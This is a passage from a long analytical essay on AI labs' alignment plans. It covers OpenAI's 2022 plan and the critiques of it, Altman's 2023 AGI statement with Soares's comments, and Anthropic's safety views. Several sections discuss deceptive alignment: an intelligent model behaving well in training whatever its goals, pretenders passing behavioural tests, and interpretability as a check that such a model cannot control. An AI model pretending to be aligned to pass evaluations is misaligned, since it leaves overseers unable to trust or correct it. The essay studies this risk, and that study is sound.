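Leike's answer fits that guess. He thought a much weaker system could clearly help, and that OpenAI would be able to show this with fairly ordinary models. His example of a safe and useful system was a theorem prover. Researchers give it a mathematical statement, it returns a proof or a counterexample, and a simple program checks every step. Even a system with bad intentions could not get a false proof past the checker.

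Wasil agreed that this would be safe and helpful. But people would still have to decide what was worth proving and express it mathematically. He thought alignment might need systems that could find new problems and propose new lines of research, and nobody could guarantee that those systems would be safe.

A commenter on *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach* distinguished between assisting alignment research and doing it. Google Docs assists it and is harmless. A tool that made researchers 20% more productive would be welcome, but nobody would call it a plan for solving alignment. The commenter thought that doing good alignment research, unlike assisting it, required strong *consequentialist reasoning*, the ability to choose actions for their results, which makes a system with bad goals dangerous.

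Leike suggested asking how much consequentialist reasoning a system would need to do 95% or 99% of the work. He pointed out that even a theorem prover trained by trial and error plans ahead in a sense, but it optimizes for nothing beyond the current theorem.

The speedup depends heavily on the share of the work AI can do. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the other 5% at their old pace, research speeds up 20 times, and at 99% it speeds up 100 times. If a theorem prover can take over only 10% of the work, the gain is about 11%, however fast it is. Leike's example therefore shows that safe assistants can exist, but not that they can do most of the research, which the plan requires. Christiano was more hopeful, finding it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI systems before a takeover became a significant risk.

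### Faster research on both sides

Critics also asked what else a research assistant would speed up. The commenter who made the 13 points thought OpenAI must be assuming that its assistants would be good only for alignment research, that it could stop people from using them for anything else, or that there would be enough time regardless, and believed none of these. Another reader pointed out that nobody would need the assistants if there were enough time regardless, and that alignment research could be too slow at present and still finish in time if assistants helped it more than they helped capabilities work. The first commenter agreed that the original claim was false and rewrote it in terms of how much the assistants would help each kind of research and who would get to use them.

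An example shows why this correction matters. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous AI is five years away. If assistants triple the speed of both, alignment takes three years and four months and dangerous AI arrives in one year and eight months, so alignment still comes second. Alignment comes first only if assistants speed it up more than twice as much as they speed up progress toward dangerous AI.

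One of Leike's answers was that companies would automate machine learning research as soon as they could, whatever his team did. This gives his team a good reason to use such tools once they exist, but not to expect a good outcome. One commenter on his essay's forum page thought this prediction also undercut the plan. If others were going to automate research anyway, OpenAI's safety researchers could leave that work to them and do something that only they would do, such as interpretability.

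Leike also argued that progress in AI had come mostly from computing power. Computing power had doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency, which depends on research, had doubled only every 16 months. At those rates, computing power grows about 26-fold in the time efficiency takes to double, so faster research might not bring AGI much closer. He did not put much weight on this argument, because the trend could change or somebody could discover a much better design.

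Leike also answered that researchers could concentrate on tasks that help alignment more than capabilities. Alignment still lacked settled concepts, so an AI that helped clarify the fundamentals would be especially useful there. Wasil thought this possible but expected AI to be best at work with quick feedback and clear measures of success, which is more typical of capabilities research. A commenter on a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, made the same point more generally, arguing that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue but can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be wrong.

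Leike's most promising answer was that automating alignment research would make it easier to shift resources to it. In 2022 the field was short of talented people, whom a company cannot easily move from other work. Once AI did much of the research, a company could speed it up by adding computer chips. He thought it would be "much easier to request" extra chips than to ask colleagues to stop work they were excited about. He also expected developers to spend more on alignment as doing so became easier, because each would want an AGI aligned with itself.

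Unlike most of his other answers, this would change the balance between capabilities and alignment research, but it depends on people outside the alignment team. Wasil estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment, and saw no reason why AI assistants would reverse that. He expected competition to push the company further towards capabilities. He also imagined a well-meaning researcher, whose assistant already doubles the speed of alignment research, arguing for a slightly larger one that would multiply it by ten. Mowshowitz added that a company gets most of the benefit of reaching AGI first but bears only a small part of the harm if everyone dies, so self-interest will not make it spend enough on safety.

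Leike had made clear that he would rather ask for chips than ask colleagues to stop capabilities research. Wasil pointed out that someone at OpenAI will have to ask those colleagues to stop anyway if the AI assistants are equally good at alignment and capabilities research.

### Good behaviour as evidence

The most technical objection concerned deceptive alignment. A commenter under Bensinger's post argued that developers can select for intelligence, because nobody can fake intelligent behaviour, but not for good goals. If good behaviour is the only way to get released, an intelligent model that knows it is in training will behave well whatever its goals are. The commenter concluded that beyond some level of intelligence, behavioural tests give no information about a model's alignment.

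Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

odds after a test = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a pretender passes)

Suppose a developer could train 1,000 models, of which 10 would be aligned and 990 would only pretend to be. The developer gives each model a test of honesty, which both kinds pass 99% of the time. On average, 9.9 aligned models and 980.1 pretenders pass, so aligned models still make up 1% of those that passed, and a hundred more tests of this kind would not change that share.

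If the pretenders are less capable and each test catches half of them, one test leaves 9.9 aligned models and 495 pretenders, so about 2% of the remaining models are aligned. Ten independent tests leave about nine aligned models and one pretender, which raises the aligned share to about 90%. Testing works very well on models that are bad at pretending, which is why OpenAI's experience with weak models could be both encouraging and misleading.

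Even a small difference in failure rates between aligned models and models pretending to be aligned helps if there are enough tests. If aligned models never fail and pretenders fail once in a hundred tests, it takes about 460 passes in a row to raise the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to 50%. But the tests have to be independent, and a model that can recognize one test can probably recognize the others.

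The commenter went further and concluded that the plan had very little chance of working. That conclusion depends on the odds, before testing, that a model is aligned, as well as on the formula. The commenter thought those odds were very low because most possible intelligent models do not share human values, but developers do not pick models at random. If their training methods produced aligned models 90% of the time, an uninformative test would leave the figure at 90%. Leike's argument that language models already know a great deal about human values is a reason to start from better odds, although a model can know what people value without sharing those values.

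A commenter on the essay's forum page restated the objection to Leike, saying that a model's motives are much harder to evaluate than its behaviour. Leike agreed that motives matter. He thought the answer depended on whether they came from the *reward model*, a separate model that learns to predict what human raters will prefer and scores the main model during training, or from something hidden inside the main model. He was optimistic about testing reward models, which researchers can do extensively, including with examples designed to fool them. In his essay, he noted that nobody had convincingly demonstrated hidden goals of this kind in existing models, and suggested that they might be easy to fix if they appeared.

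This only partly answers the objection. With a reward model that is correct in every case, researchers know what they rewarded, but a pretender earns the same rewards as an aligned model. The lack of demonstrations in 2022 was also weak evidence, because the objection is about models more capable than the ones that existed then. Researchers need evidence that a pretender cannot control. For example, suppose a tool that inspects a model's internals raises an alarm for 60% of pretenders and 5% of aligned models. If a model passes this inspection, its odds of being aligned rise by a factor of about 2.4, however well it can pretend. OpenAI had admitted in August that it was investing too little in this kind of research.

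### A plan to find a plan

The commenter who made the 13 points also complained that OpenAI had published only a "meta-plan", not a plan. The commenter's rough paraphrase was that alignment looks hard and nobody knows how to solve it, so OpenAI will build an AI that makes people smarter and then try again. OpenAI had written that interpretability and robustness were important, but the commenter could not find the step that would fail without them. Similarly, a mathematical proof is probably wrong if it never uses an assumption that the theorem depends on.

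Wentworth replied to the idea of using AI to help align AI with *Godzilla Strategies*, which mocks the approach by comparing it to releasing one monster to fight another. For debate and similar methods, he linked to *Rant on Problem Factorization*, which attacks the hope that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small parts.

Wasil tried to write out the missing plan. He listed six things that OpenAI had to do:

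1. build a model that can help with alignment research;
2. use it mainly for that purpose, and slow down capabilities research when necessary;
3. evaluate the ideas it produces;
4. decide when it is safe to build a more powerful one;
5. use an aligned system to end the period of acute danger;
6. work out what kind of future people want.

He thought OpenAI had dealt adequately with building the model but had said too little about slowing down, and that its proposed measures of success were unlikely to detect deception. He found nothing about the last three steps. A January review, *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.*, took its title from a checklist managers use to set goals, which should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound.

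Leike would not have disputed the basic description, since OpenAI had said as much in August. His modest goal avoided the need for a complete solution at the start. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a finished solution, because most research begins without one and MIRI's own challenge allowed for plans that branch according to what a company learns.

But it does not answer the more practical complaint. The reader who made the 13 points wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions openly, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a procedure that would force it to change course if those assumptions proved wrong. OpenAI could have done all of this in 2022 without knowing how to solve alignment. Leike's rule about the burden of proof could have been the basis for such a procedure, but he did not turn it into one.

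### What readers found without MIRI

The commenter who wrote the 13 points sorted them by origin, as Yudkowsky had asked. Three were original as far as the commenter knew: the doubt that OpenAI's leadership had endorsed the plan, the suspicion that the alignment team had no power over the company's other research, and the paraphrase about building an AI and then trying again. The commenter described three others as more or less copied from MIRI: that OpenAI had no way to notice its assumptions failing, that it might solve only part of alignment, and that it had not said what it would do with an aligned AGI.

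The origin of the other seven was unclear. They included the objections about warning shots, dangerous assistants and faster capabilities research. The commenter guessed that someone might still have thought of two or three of the seven if MIRI had disappeared six years earlier.

The other replies are harder to classify. MIRI's challenge did not prompt Wentworth's posts, which he had already written, but a list of links cannot show how much he drew on MIRI's earlier work. Wasil openly relied on the sharp left turn and on Yudkowsky's standards for an organization fit to build AGI. The commenter who argued from probabilities named no source, but Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in June.

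On this evidence, readers could apply MIRI's arguments to a new plan without help, and did so within days. The points one reader could confidently claim as original were mostly about OpenAI as an organization, and needed no theory of how an AI might deceive its trainers. For example, anyone who had worked in a large company could have asked whether the people who wrote the plan had the authority to carry it out.

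## OpenAI's 2023 statement on planning for AGI and Nate Soares's comments on it

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 February 2023, less than three months after MIRI's challenge. Altman thanked ten people by name for reviewing drafts, including Soares, Christiano and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

In the August 2022 plan, three researchers had explained which alignment techniques they were developing. Altman's statement was about company strategy: how OpenAI would release its products, who should share in the benefits of AGI, how the company's legal structure restrained it, and what auditors and governments should be able to see. His few sentences on alignment techniques restated the last two steps of the researchers' plan. This at least gave an answer to the reader who had suspected in December that OpenAI's leadership had never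 endorsed it.

Altman thought AGI could bring great abundance but also misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. He did not think it possible or desirable to stop its development forever. His main policy was continuous deployment, releasing successively stronger systems so that OpenAI and society could learn from each one. He wrote that OpenAI would become more cautious as its systems approached AGI and would act as if the risks were existential, even though some people in the field considered them fictitious.

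He also listed safeguards he thought companies like OpenAI would need, including independent audits before the release of new systems, public standards for when to stop a training run, and government insight into the largest runs. He wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. He gave no dates or thresholds for these measures, though he said OpenAI would return to the subject of audits later that year.

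### Comments on a private draft

Altman had shared a draft with Soares, who commented on it in the hope of starting a discussion, but none followed. After OpenAI published the statement, Soares posted his comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, placing each between the draft passage and the final wording. He withheld some of the draft at Altman's request.

Soares also added blunter versions of many comments. He suspected that he had phrased his disagreements too gently and noted so many points of agreement that his objections looked minor, when he thought the two of them disagreed about major things.

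Soares concluded that Altman had cut or reworded passages so that they allowed for more views of the future, sometimes including Soares's, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his probabilities on the important questions. The changes to the text are easy to check by comparing the two versions, but the claim about Altman's probabilities is a guess. Edits are poor evidence of what an author believes, because he can soften a sentence out of politeness, or change his mind and leave the sentence alone. Nine other named people had also reviewed drafts, so no one can be sure which edits Soares caused.

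### The argument over continuous deployment

In the draft, Altman wrote that OpenAI had to release less powerful systems to "avoid" having only one shot to get AGI right. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try. Soares did not think that releasing weak systems would help with the one-shot problems he expected. He also thought the argument looked like a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more powerful. Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize". Soares replied that minimizing the problem would take much more than continuous deployment, and that none of the leading companies seemed on track to acquire what else was needed.

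The new word is more accurate, and the difference could matter a lot. Suppose an AGI will be safe only if 20 separate safeguards all work, and each has a 90% chance of working the first time. The chance that they all work is about 12%. If OpenAI has already tested and fixed 15 of them on weaker products, only five remain, and the chance rises to 59%. That would be an excellent reason to deploy weaker systems first. But Soares expected the problems that weak systems cannot reveal to be the hardest ones. If each of the last five safeguards has only a 50% chance of working, the chance that they all work falls to about 3%.

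Altman also argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, because it gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulations. Soares did not expect continuous deployment to smooth out the changes he had in mind, and pointed out that some people predict a sharp change that has almost nothing to do with how companies release their products. Altman left the passage unchanged, and Soares added that if it was meant to answer MIRI's concerns, it was not a very good answer.

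A company can make the public's experience of AI gradual through its release schedule, but whether the newest system's abilities grow gradually depends on how they develop during training. The sharp left turn is a prediction about how abilities grow. If a model's abilities jump in the middle of a training run, the public's experience with the previous model will not slow the jump, although it may make governments quicker to respond.

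Altman did remove one claim from this part of the statement, that a gradual transition would let people learn as much as possible from OpenAI's deployments. Soares had noted that a company could learn from its existing systems in other ways, such as interpretability research. In the final version, Altman wrote only that society and AI could "co-evolve" and that people could work out what they wanted while the stakes were fairly low.

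Altman and Soares agreed that a slow *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be easier to make safe. Altman thought AGI developers might have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Soares liked this idea, but the only plan he had heard for achieving it was continuous deployment, which he did not expect to help much.

Altman had also written that if the downsides of deployment came to outweigh the upsides, OpenAI would significantly change its plans. Soares said he could not quite tell what this meant and asked for more detail. Altman specified that OpenAI would change its plans "around continuous deployment", but still did not say what would trigger the change or what the company would do instead. One reader took the sentence to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop releasing models and reassess, but OpenAI could also have kept this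 promise by delaying a single product.

### Access to early AGI and control over it

One of Altman's three principles was to share the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance widely and fairly. Soares fully supported sharing the benefits. He objected to sharing access early on, because he expected the first AGIs to be able to overpower the rest of the world. Giving everyone equal access to them sounded to him like putting a nuclear bomb in every household. He thought wide access would be essential once the period of acute danger was over.

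Soares also doubted that a committee could be trusted to keep the world from being destroyed in the short term. Altman had called for public consultation on major decisions. Soares agreed that the will of all humans should help determine where superintelligence takes the future, but he did not think this required any particular voting procedure. He expected a pretty bad result if everyone voted for a favourite form of government and an AGI imposed the winner. He was equally opposed to a small group taking personal control of the world. He accepted that people might build defensive technology in secret to buy time, and said that ideally governments would do it.

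Altman left the principle unchanged. The disagreement follows from their different expectations about early AGI. Wide access prevents any single company from becoming too powerful if the first AGI is one of several similar products and rivals can match it within months, but it lets more people cause a catastrophe if that AGI can overpower everyone else. Altman's view later hardened. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) made resisting the concentration of power his first principle and wrote that OpenAI's goal was to put truly general AI into as many hands as possible.

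Altman did change a related phrase in the draft, which said he wanted AGI to be an amplifier of "human will". Soares answered that a good future is more fragile than that, and that increasing everybody's power at once might be like spoiling a child. Altman replaced "human will" with "humanity". Soares thought the new wording sounded written to win applause, although he could accept some readings of it.

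### Progress on safety and on capabilities

Altman wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Soares agreed that the two were often connected. But he thought, as he had in December, that alignment research lagged far behind the existing models. He wrote that everyone would die if the ratio of capabilities to alignment research stayed the same, or even improved slightly.

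In the published version, Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. This was probably his most substantial concession, and the only one that directly concerned how OpenAI divided its effort. He did not say how to measure the ratio or how far it had to rise.

The ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress can also improve while the gap between them grows. Suppose a company makes 10 units of progress on capabilities and one on safety in one year, then 20 and three the next. The ratio has improved from 0.10 to 0.15, but capabilities progress exceeds safety progress by 17 units in the second year, up from nine in the first. If safety work has to reach a certain level before capabilities reach a dangerous one, the company can satisfy Altman's sentence every year and still finish that work too late.

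Near the end of the draft, Altman also deleted a sentence that referred to the August 2022 plan. Its wording is not public. Soares had commented that the approach basically would not work unless the early systems were already very well aligned, and OpenAI had itself admitted this risk in August.

Although the sentence was cut, the statement still included Altman's plan to use AI to find better alignment techniques. Three years later, OpenAI depended on that plan more heavily. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman, the chief executive, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that they would need AI systems working alongside their researchers to make sufficient progress on alignment. Fortune (2026) reported that September that OpenAI acknowledged it did not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned AI systems that fully automate their own improvement.

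### Scott Alexander and the oil company

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared Altman's statement to one that ExxonMobil might issue about climate change. In this imagined statement, the company declares that preventing climate change is its core value, says it has listened to leading environmentalists, and promises to do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat. Until then, it will go on selling oil. Alexander thought an environmentalist would be pleased by this and then start to wonder when the threat was supposed to begin.

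Alexander acknowledged that every half degree of warming does some harm, whereas an AI system may do hardly any until it reaches a dangerous level. But he argued that harmless chatbots still reduce the time left for alignment research, because the research behind them brings dangerous systems closer. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. If they were right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of 20, although he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

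Alexander also pointed out that Altman's argument for gradual change did not support OpenAI's pace. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

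This objection does not depend on a sharp left turn, so someone who expects AI to improve smoothly, as Altman did, can still ask why OpenAI left so little time between releases.

### The case for building sooner

Altman gave part of the answer in a footnote. AGI could arrive soon or late, and the takeoff could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, partly because of the risk of a *compute overhang*. If AI research pauses while manufacturers keep making chips, a large stock of computing power builds up. Whoever then discovers how to build AGI can use all of it at once, which makes the takeoff fast. If developers reach AGI while computing power is still scarce, they have to wait for more chips before they can go much further.

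Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasons, but he reconstructed three arguments from debates he had heard. One, which resembles the footnote, is that if researchers find the efficient methods now, an AI slightly smarter than people will not be able to make itself vastly smarter by finding them later. People could then study that AI for longer before anything more dangerous existed, and it might help with alignment.

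Another argument concerns when a careful company should use its lead over careless rivals. If it is two years ahead, it can slow down for two years now and study chatbots, or slow down for two years just before AGI and study systems much more like the dangerous ones. It would learn more from the second option, so it should keep going at full speed for now. Alexander's third argument was that faster progress might produce a warning shot several years before the real danger, leaving governments and companies time to respond.

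Alexander thought these arguments held only if speeding up now would gain time later, a little time later was worth a lot of time now, and everyone would behave well when the moment came. He doubted all of this. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and several other companies had comparable models within months of OpenAI's own advances. The alignment researchers he talked to already had plenty of work to do on existing systems. One told him that the case for going faster had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

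The argument about spending a lead is the most convincing, because even Soares expected researchers to need some trial and error with advanced systems. But it works only if the company eventually slows down, and Altman did not commit OpenAI to doing so at any particular point. The argument about scarce computing power fits badly with what OpenAI did next. By April 2026 Altman was explaining why the company bought huge amounts of computing power and was pushing to build data centres around the world.

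Altman may also have thought a very fast takeoff unlikely. On another forum page, one reader argued that a person can know MIRI's arguments well, find them implausible and reasonably plan for something else. Another replied that Altman should at least have answered them. A third, who agreed that a slow takeoff was much more likely, put the chance of a fast one at 1% to 5%. That is low enough to justify spending most of one's effort on other scenarios, but still high for an event that could kill everyone, and continuous deployment offers little protection against a fast takeoff.

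The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI later came to see AGI as a continuous process and its 2019 decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model as too cautious, a result of expecting a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that OpenAI had already followed the gradual approach it now recommended by releasing GPT-2 in stages. He said many safety experts had appreciated this caution given what people knew at the time.

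In April 2026 Altman called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to deploy its models gradually. The episode is evidence that staged releases can correct excessive fear with little downside. Because GPT-2 was not dangerous, the episode cannot show that staged releases would reveal a real danger in time.

### Firm commitments and the clause on assisting rivals

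Alexander still welcomed the statement. He hoped OpenAI was changing from a safety laggard into a model for other companies, and he thought critics should thank it and try to make its promises firmer. He was wary partly because he had been surprised by the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had also written well about doing good. He set himself a reminder to check in March 2024 whether the promises had led to anything.

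Alexander's main example was a clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter that Altman had referred to. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asked who would decide whether a project had such a chance, whether it was safety-conscious, and what counted as AGI. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer plans stating what would activate the commitment and what the company would then do. This would be like ExxonMobil making a legally binding promise to change course when warming passed 1.5°C.

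OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how hard these questions become once money depends on them. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how this condition changed. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. They appear to have dropped the condition in April 2026.

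### What became of the arrangements Soares praised

Soares called the Charter clause "really cool" and the cap on shareholders' returns "also rad". He responded "hooray" to OpenAI's promise to treat the risks as existential. But he warned that approving of a sentence did not mean he thought the company had absorbed it. Actions ultimately mattered to him, and he thought it likely that OpenAI would not live up to its admirable words and was on track to get everyone killed.

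In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but did not mention carrying over the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change in court, agreed not to object after obtaining 20 concessions, including that the new company would adopt the Charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called this important, but said the promise to assist rivals would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it was not.

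Altman left the promise out of his April 2026 principles, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That goes slightly too far, because OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which contained the promise. The day after Altman published the principles, Willison found that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI had not answered Alexander's questions about the promise.

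Altman now wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June, he and Pachocki supported an international organization that would make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. This is closer to what MIRI had been seeking since 2024 than anything in the 2023 statement. But an international organization needs many governments to agree, whereas OpenAI could have honoured the Charter clause without anyone else's agreement.

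OpenAI has removed the cap on investors' returns that it introduced in 2019. The economist Luigi Zingales put the cap at 100 times the amount invested, with any further profit going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In 2023 Altman said the cap removed the incentive to chase unlimited profits by deploying something catastrophically dangerous. When he announced its removal in May 2025, he said it had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies.

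*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* (2025) offers a less flattering explanation. The cap matters only if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, so investors had little reason to oppose it unless they thought that might happen. Both explanations could be true. Altman gave competition as the reason for dropping the cap, but competition also increases the pressure to take risks that the cap was supposed to reduce.

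The nonprofit received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. On one set of assumptions in the same article, AGI could make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. The old caps would have sent the overwhelming majority of that to the nonprofit, whereas its 26% would be worth about $8 trillion before any extra shares. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the 15-year deadline gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public.

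The nonprofit kept some power over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, and the new company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. But at the time of the restructuring, all but one member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board, so the same people must set aside the company's commercial interests when they judge whether its products are safe.

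OpenAI's promise of caution is harder to assess. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company had removed "safely" from its mission statement. In April 2026 Altman still promised to err on the side of caution when the evidence was uncertain, and to relax constraints as evidence came in. OpenAI also paused some of its training that year after incidents involving its AI agents, which is stronger evidence of caution than the wording of a mission statement.

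## What Anthropic and DeepMind's alignment team published

Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind published an alignment plan in the three months after MIRI's challenge. On 7 March 2023, DeepMind's alignment team shared slides about its strategy, and the next day Anthropic published a long account of its views on AI safety. Before then, people who wanted to know Anthropic's strategy had to ask around.

### Guessing at Anthropic's strategy

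Someone deciding whether to join Anthropic's operations team read the company's papers, talked to people inside and outside it, and posted *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* on the forum LessWrong in February 2023. According to the post, Anthropic's leaders believed that nobody could solve alignment separately from developing AGI. They wanted Anthropic to be one of the top companies, with models about as advanced as those of OpenAI and DeepMind, and they had taken outside investment because such models are expensive.

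The writer listed the premises that would have to hold for this strategy to make sense. Some were technical, such as that AGI will be an extension of present-day deep learning and that findings about current models will remain relevant to much more advanced ones. Others were about Anthropic itself. The company would have to advance a solution to alignment more than it advances AGI, give up profits or brilliant recruits when safety requires it, despite pressure from investors, and change its strategy if a better one appears.

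Outsiders had no good way to check the premises about Anthropic. Employees told the writer that the founders had led safety and policy work at OpenAI and that the company tried to hire people who took the risks seriously. A commenter replied that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Another asked what would happen if employees questioned whether Anthropic should be making AI more powerful at all. The writer thought credible arguments could change the company's direction, but conceded that nobody had tested this and that people who chose to work there already mostly agreed with the strategy.

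One reader asked why Anthropic was not replying to MIRI's challenge. Another asked what Anthropic thought of Yudkowsky's arguments, what evidence would change its mind about learning by experiment, whether it would help a rival close to AGI, and what it would do with an AGI of its own. This reader praised OpenAI and DeepMind's alignment team for engaging with such questions and was surprised that Anthropic had engaged the least. A third reread the post and realized that it did not reveal Anthropic's strategy. This reader considered a strategy a kind of prediction about one's own actions, and so thought outsiders should be able to tell from Anthropic's which actions to expect and which to rule out.

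Critics still had to rely on the February post, which was a job applicant's notes. In *Call to demand answers from Anthropic*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter questioned the claim that Anthropic had joined an AI arms race and asked for the reasons behind it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, replied with a link to the post.

### Three scenarios for alignment

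In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it expected developers to use about 1,000 times more computing power for their largest models within five years, whereas the increase between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had been about 250-fold. It concluded that there was a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It also wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably. It compared people supervising an AI much more competent than themselves to a chess novice, who can hardly ever spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

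Anthropic divided the possibilities for how hard alignment would be into three scenarios and described its role in each. It did not claim to know which scenario was correct.

In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF are nearly sufficient, and advanced AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through safety failures. The main dangers are then misuse, job losses and shifts in international power. Anthropic's alignment work would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner, and the company might move some of its effort to these problems.

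In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for the dangers and for safe ways to train powerful systems, then share what it found. It expected its research to make the most difference in this scenario.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly smarter than people, or give it values, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then collect evidence that safety techniques could not work and "sound the alarm" so that governments and other institutions could stop dangerous AI development. In a slightly less pessimistic version, the world would pause AI progress and put its effort into safety research.

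This is much closer to MIRI's view than anything in OpenAI's August plan. Anthropic accepted that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, which Soares had tried to illustrate with his imaginary company OpenMind. It wrote that developers should therefore assume they might be in the pessimistic scenario until they had enough evidence otherwise.

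Anthropic did not publish odds for the scenarios. When readers on LessWrong asked for them, an Anthropic employee declined to give an official figure. The employee thought that staff, on average, saw all levels of difficulty as about equally likely because there was almost no evidence either way, though individual views ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic. The employee called a 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario.

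That June, Chris Olah, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, published a graph of the same idea. Its horizontal axis ran from trivial problems to impossible ones, with the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science) in between. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) had thought that Yudkowsky should be humbler about his despair, but the graph made him look more favourably on Yudkowsky's bluntness. If the uncertainty is as wide as Olah drew it, a very pessimistic estimate is reasonable and worth hearing, although an optimist could say the same of a very optimistic one.

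### The research portfolio

Anthropic did not know which scenario was real, so it spread its research across them and called this a portfolio. It aimed both to make AI systems safer and to find out how safe they were.

Anthropic divided its research into three kinds. Capabilities research aims to make models better at tasks in general, and Anthropic generally did not publish it. *Alignment capabilities* research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles. *Alignment science* looks for weaknesses in those methods and studies whether they will still work on stronger models. Anthropic compared alignment capabilities research to a blue team that defends a computer network, and alignment science to a red team that attacks it.

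Much of Anthropic's portfolio resembled OpenAI's plan. Anthropic thought scalable oversight might be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human ability. Like Leike, it was encouraged by how much language models already learn about human values.

Anthropic was also interested in *process-oriented learning*, which rewards a system for working in ways that human experts understand and approve of, regardless of the result. An AI that manages investments, for example, would be rewarded for sound analysis even in a year when it lost money, so it would gain nothing from a profitable fraud. Anthropic thought this might be enough to keep systems safe up to human ability and somewhat beyond. But the approach runs into the dilemma Christiano had described in his comments on OpenAI's plan, because an AI is less useful if the experts approve only of what they understand.

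Anthropic relied more than OpenAI on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network is computing. It reasoned that if its training methods succeeded, its models would pass even very hard tests of good behaviour, including ones that tempted them to misbehave, but so would a deceptively aligned model. Anthropic thought that telling the two apart would be almost impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It called this research a big, risky bet.

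Anthropic largely accepted the objection from December that behavioural tests cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that is capable of pretending to be aligned. In response, it bet on evidence from inspecting models' internals, which OpenAI had admitted it was neglecting. Researchers had so far found understandable parts in image models and small language models, but nobody had inspected a large model well enough to tell whether it was pretending.

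The employee who answered questions on LessWrong described other ways to detect a model that is only pretending to be aligned. A model may try to deceive people before it is good at it, so researchers can look for clumsy attempts in small models or early in training. They can also deliberately supervise a weak model badly, see whether it becomes misaligned, and measure how the result changes with the model's size and the quality of the supervision. MIRI would doubt that a pattern found in a model much less capable than the researchers carries over to one more capable than they are.

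The same employee admitted that Anthropic was for now investing more in the easier scenarios, where it could make quick progress and perhaps raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. The company also learned a lot by trying the simplest methods first, beginning with just asking the model to behave. Researchers also cannot study how an easy method fails until somebody has built it.

### Building frontier models in order to study them

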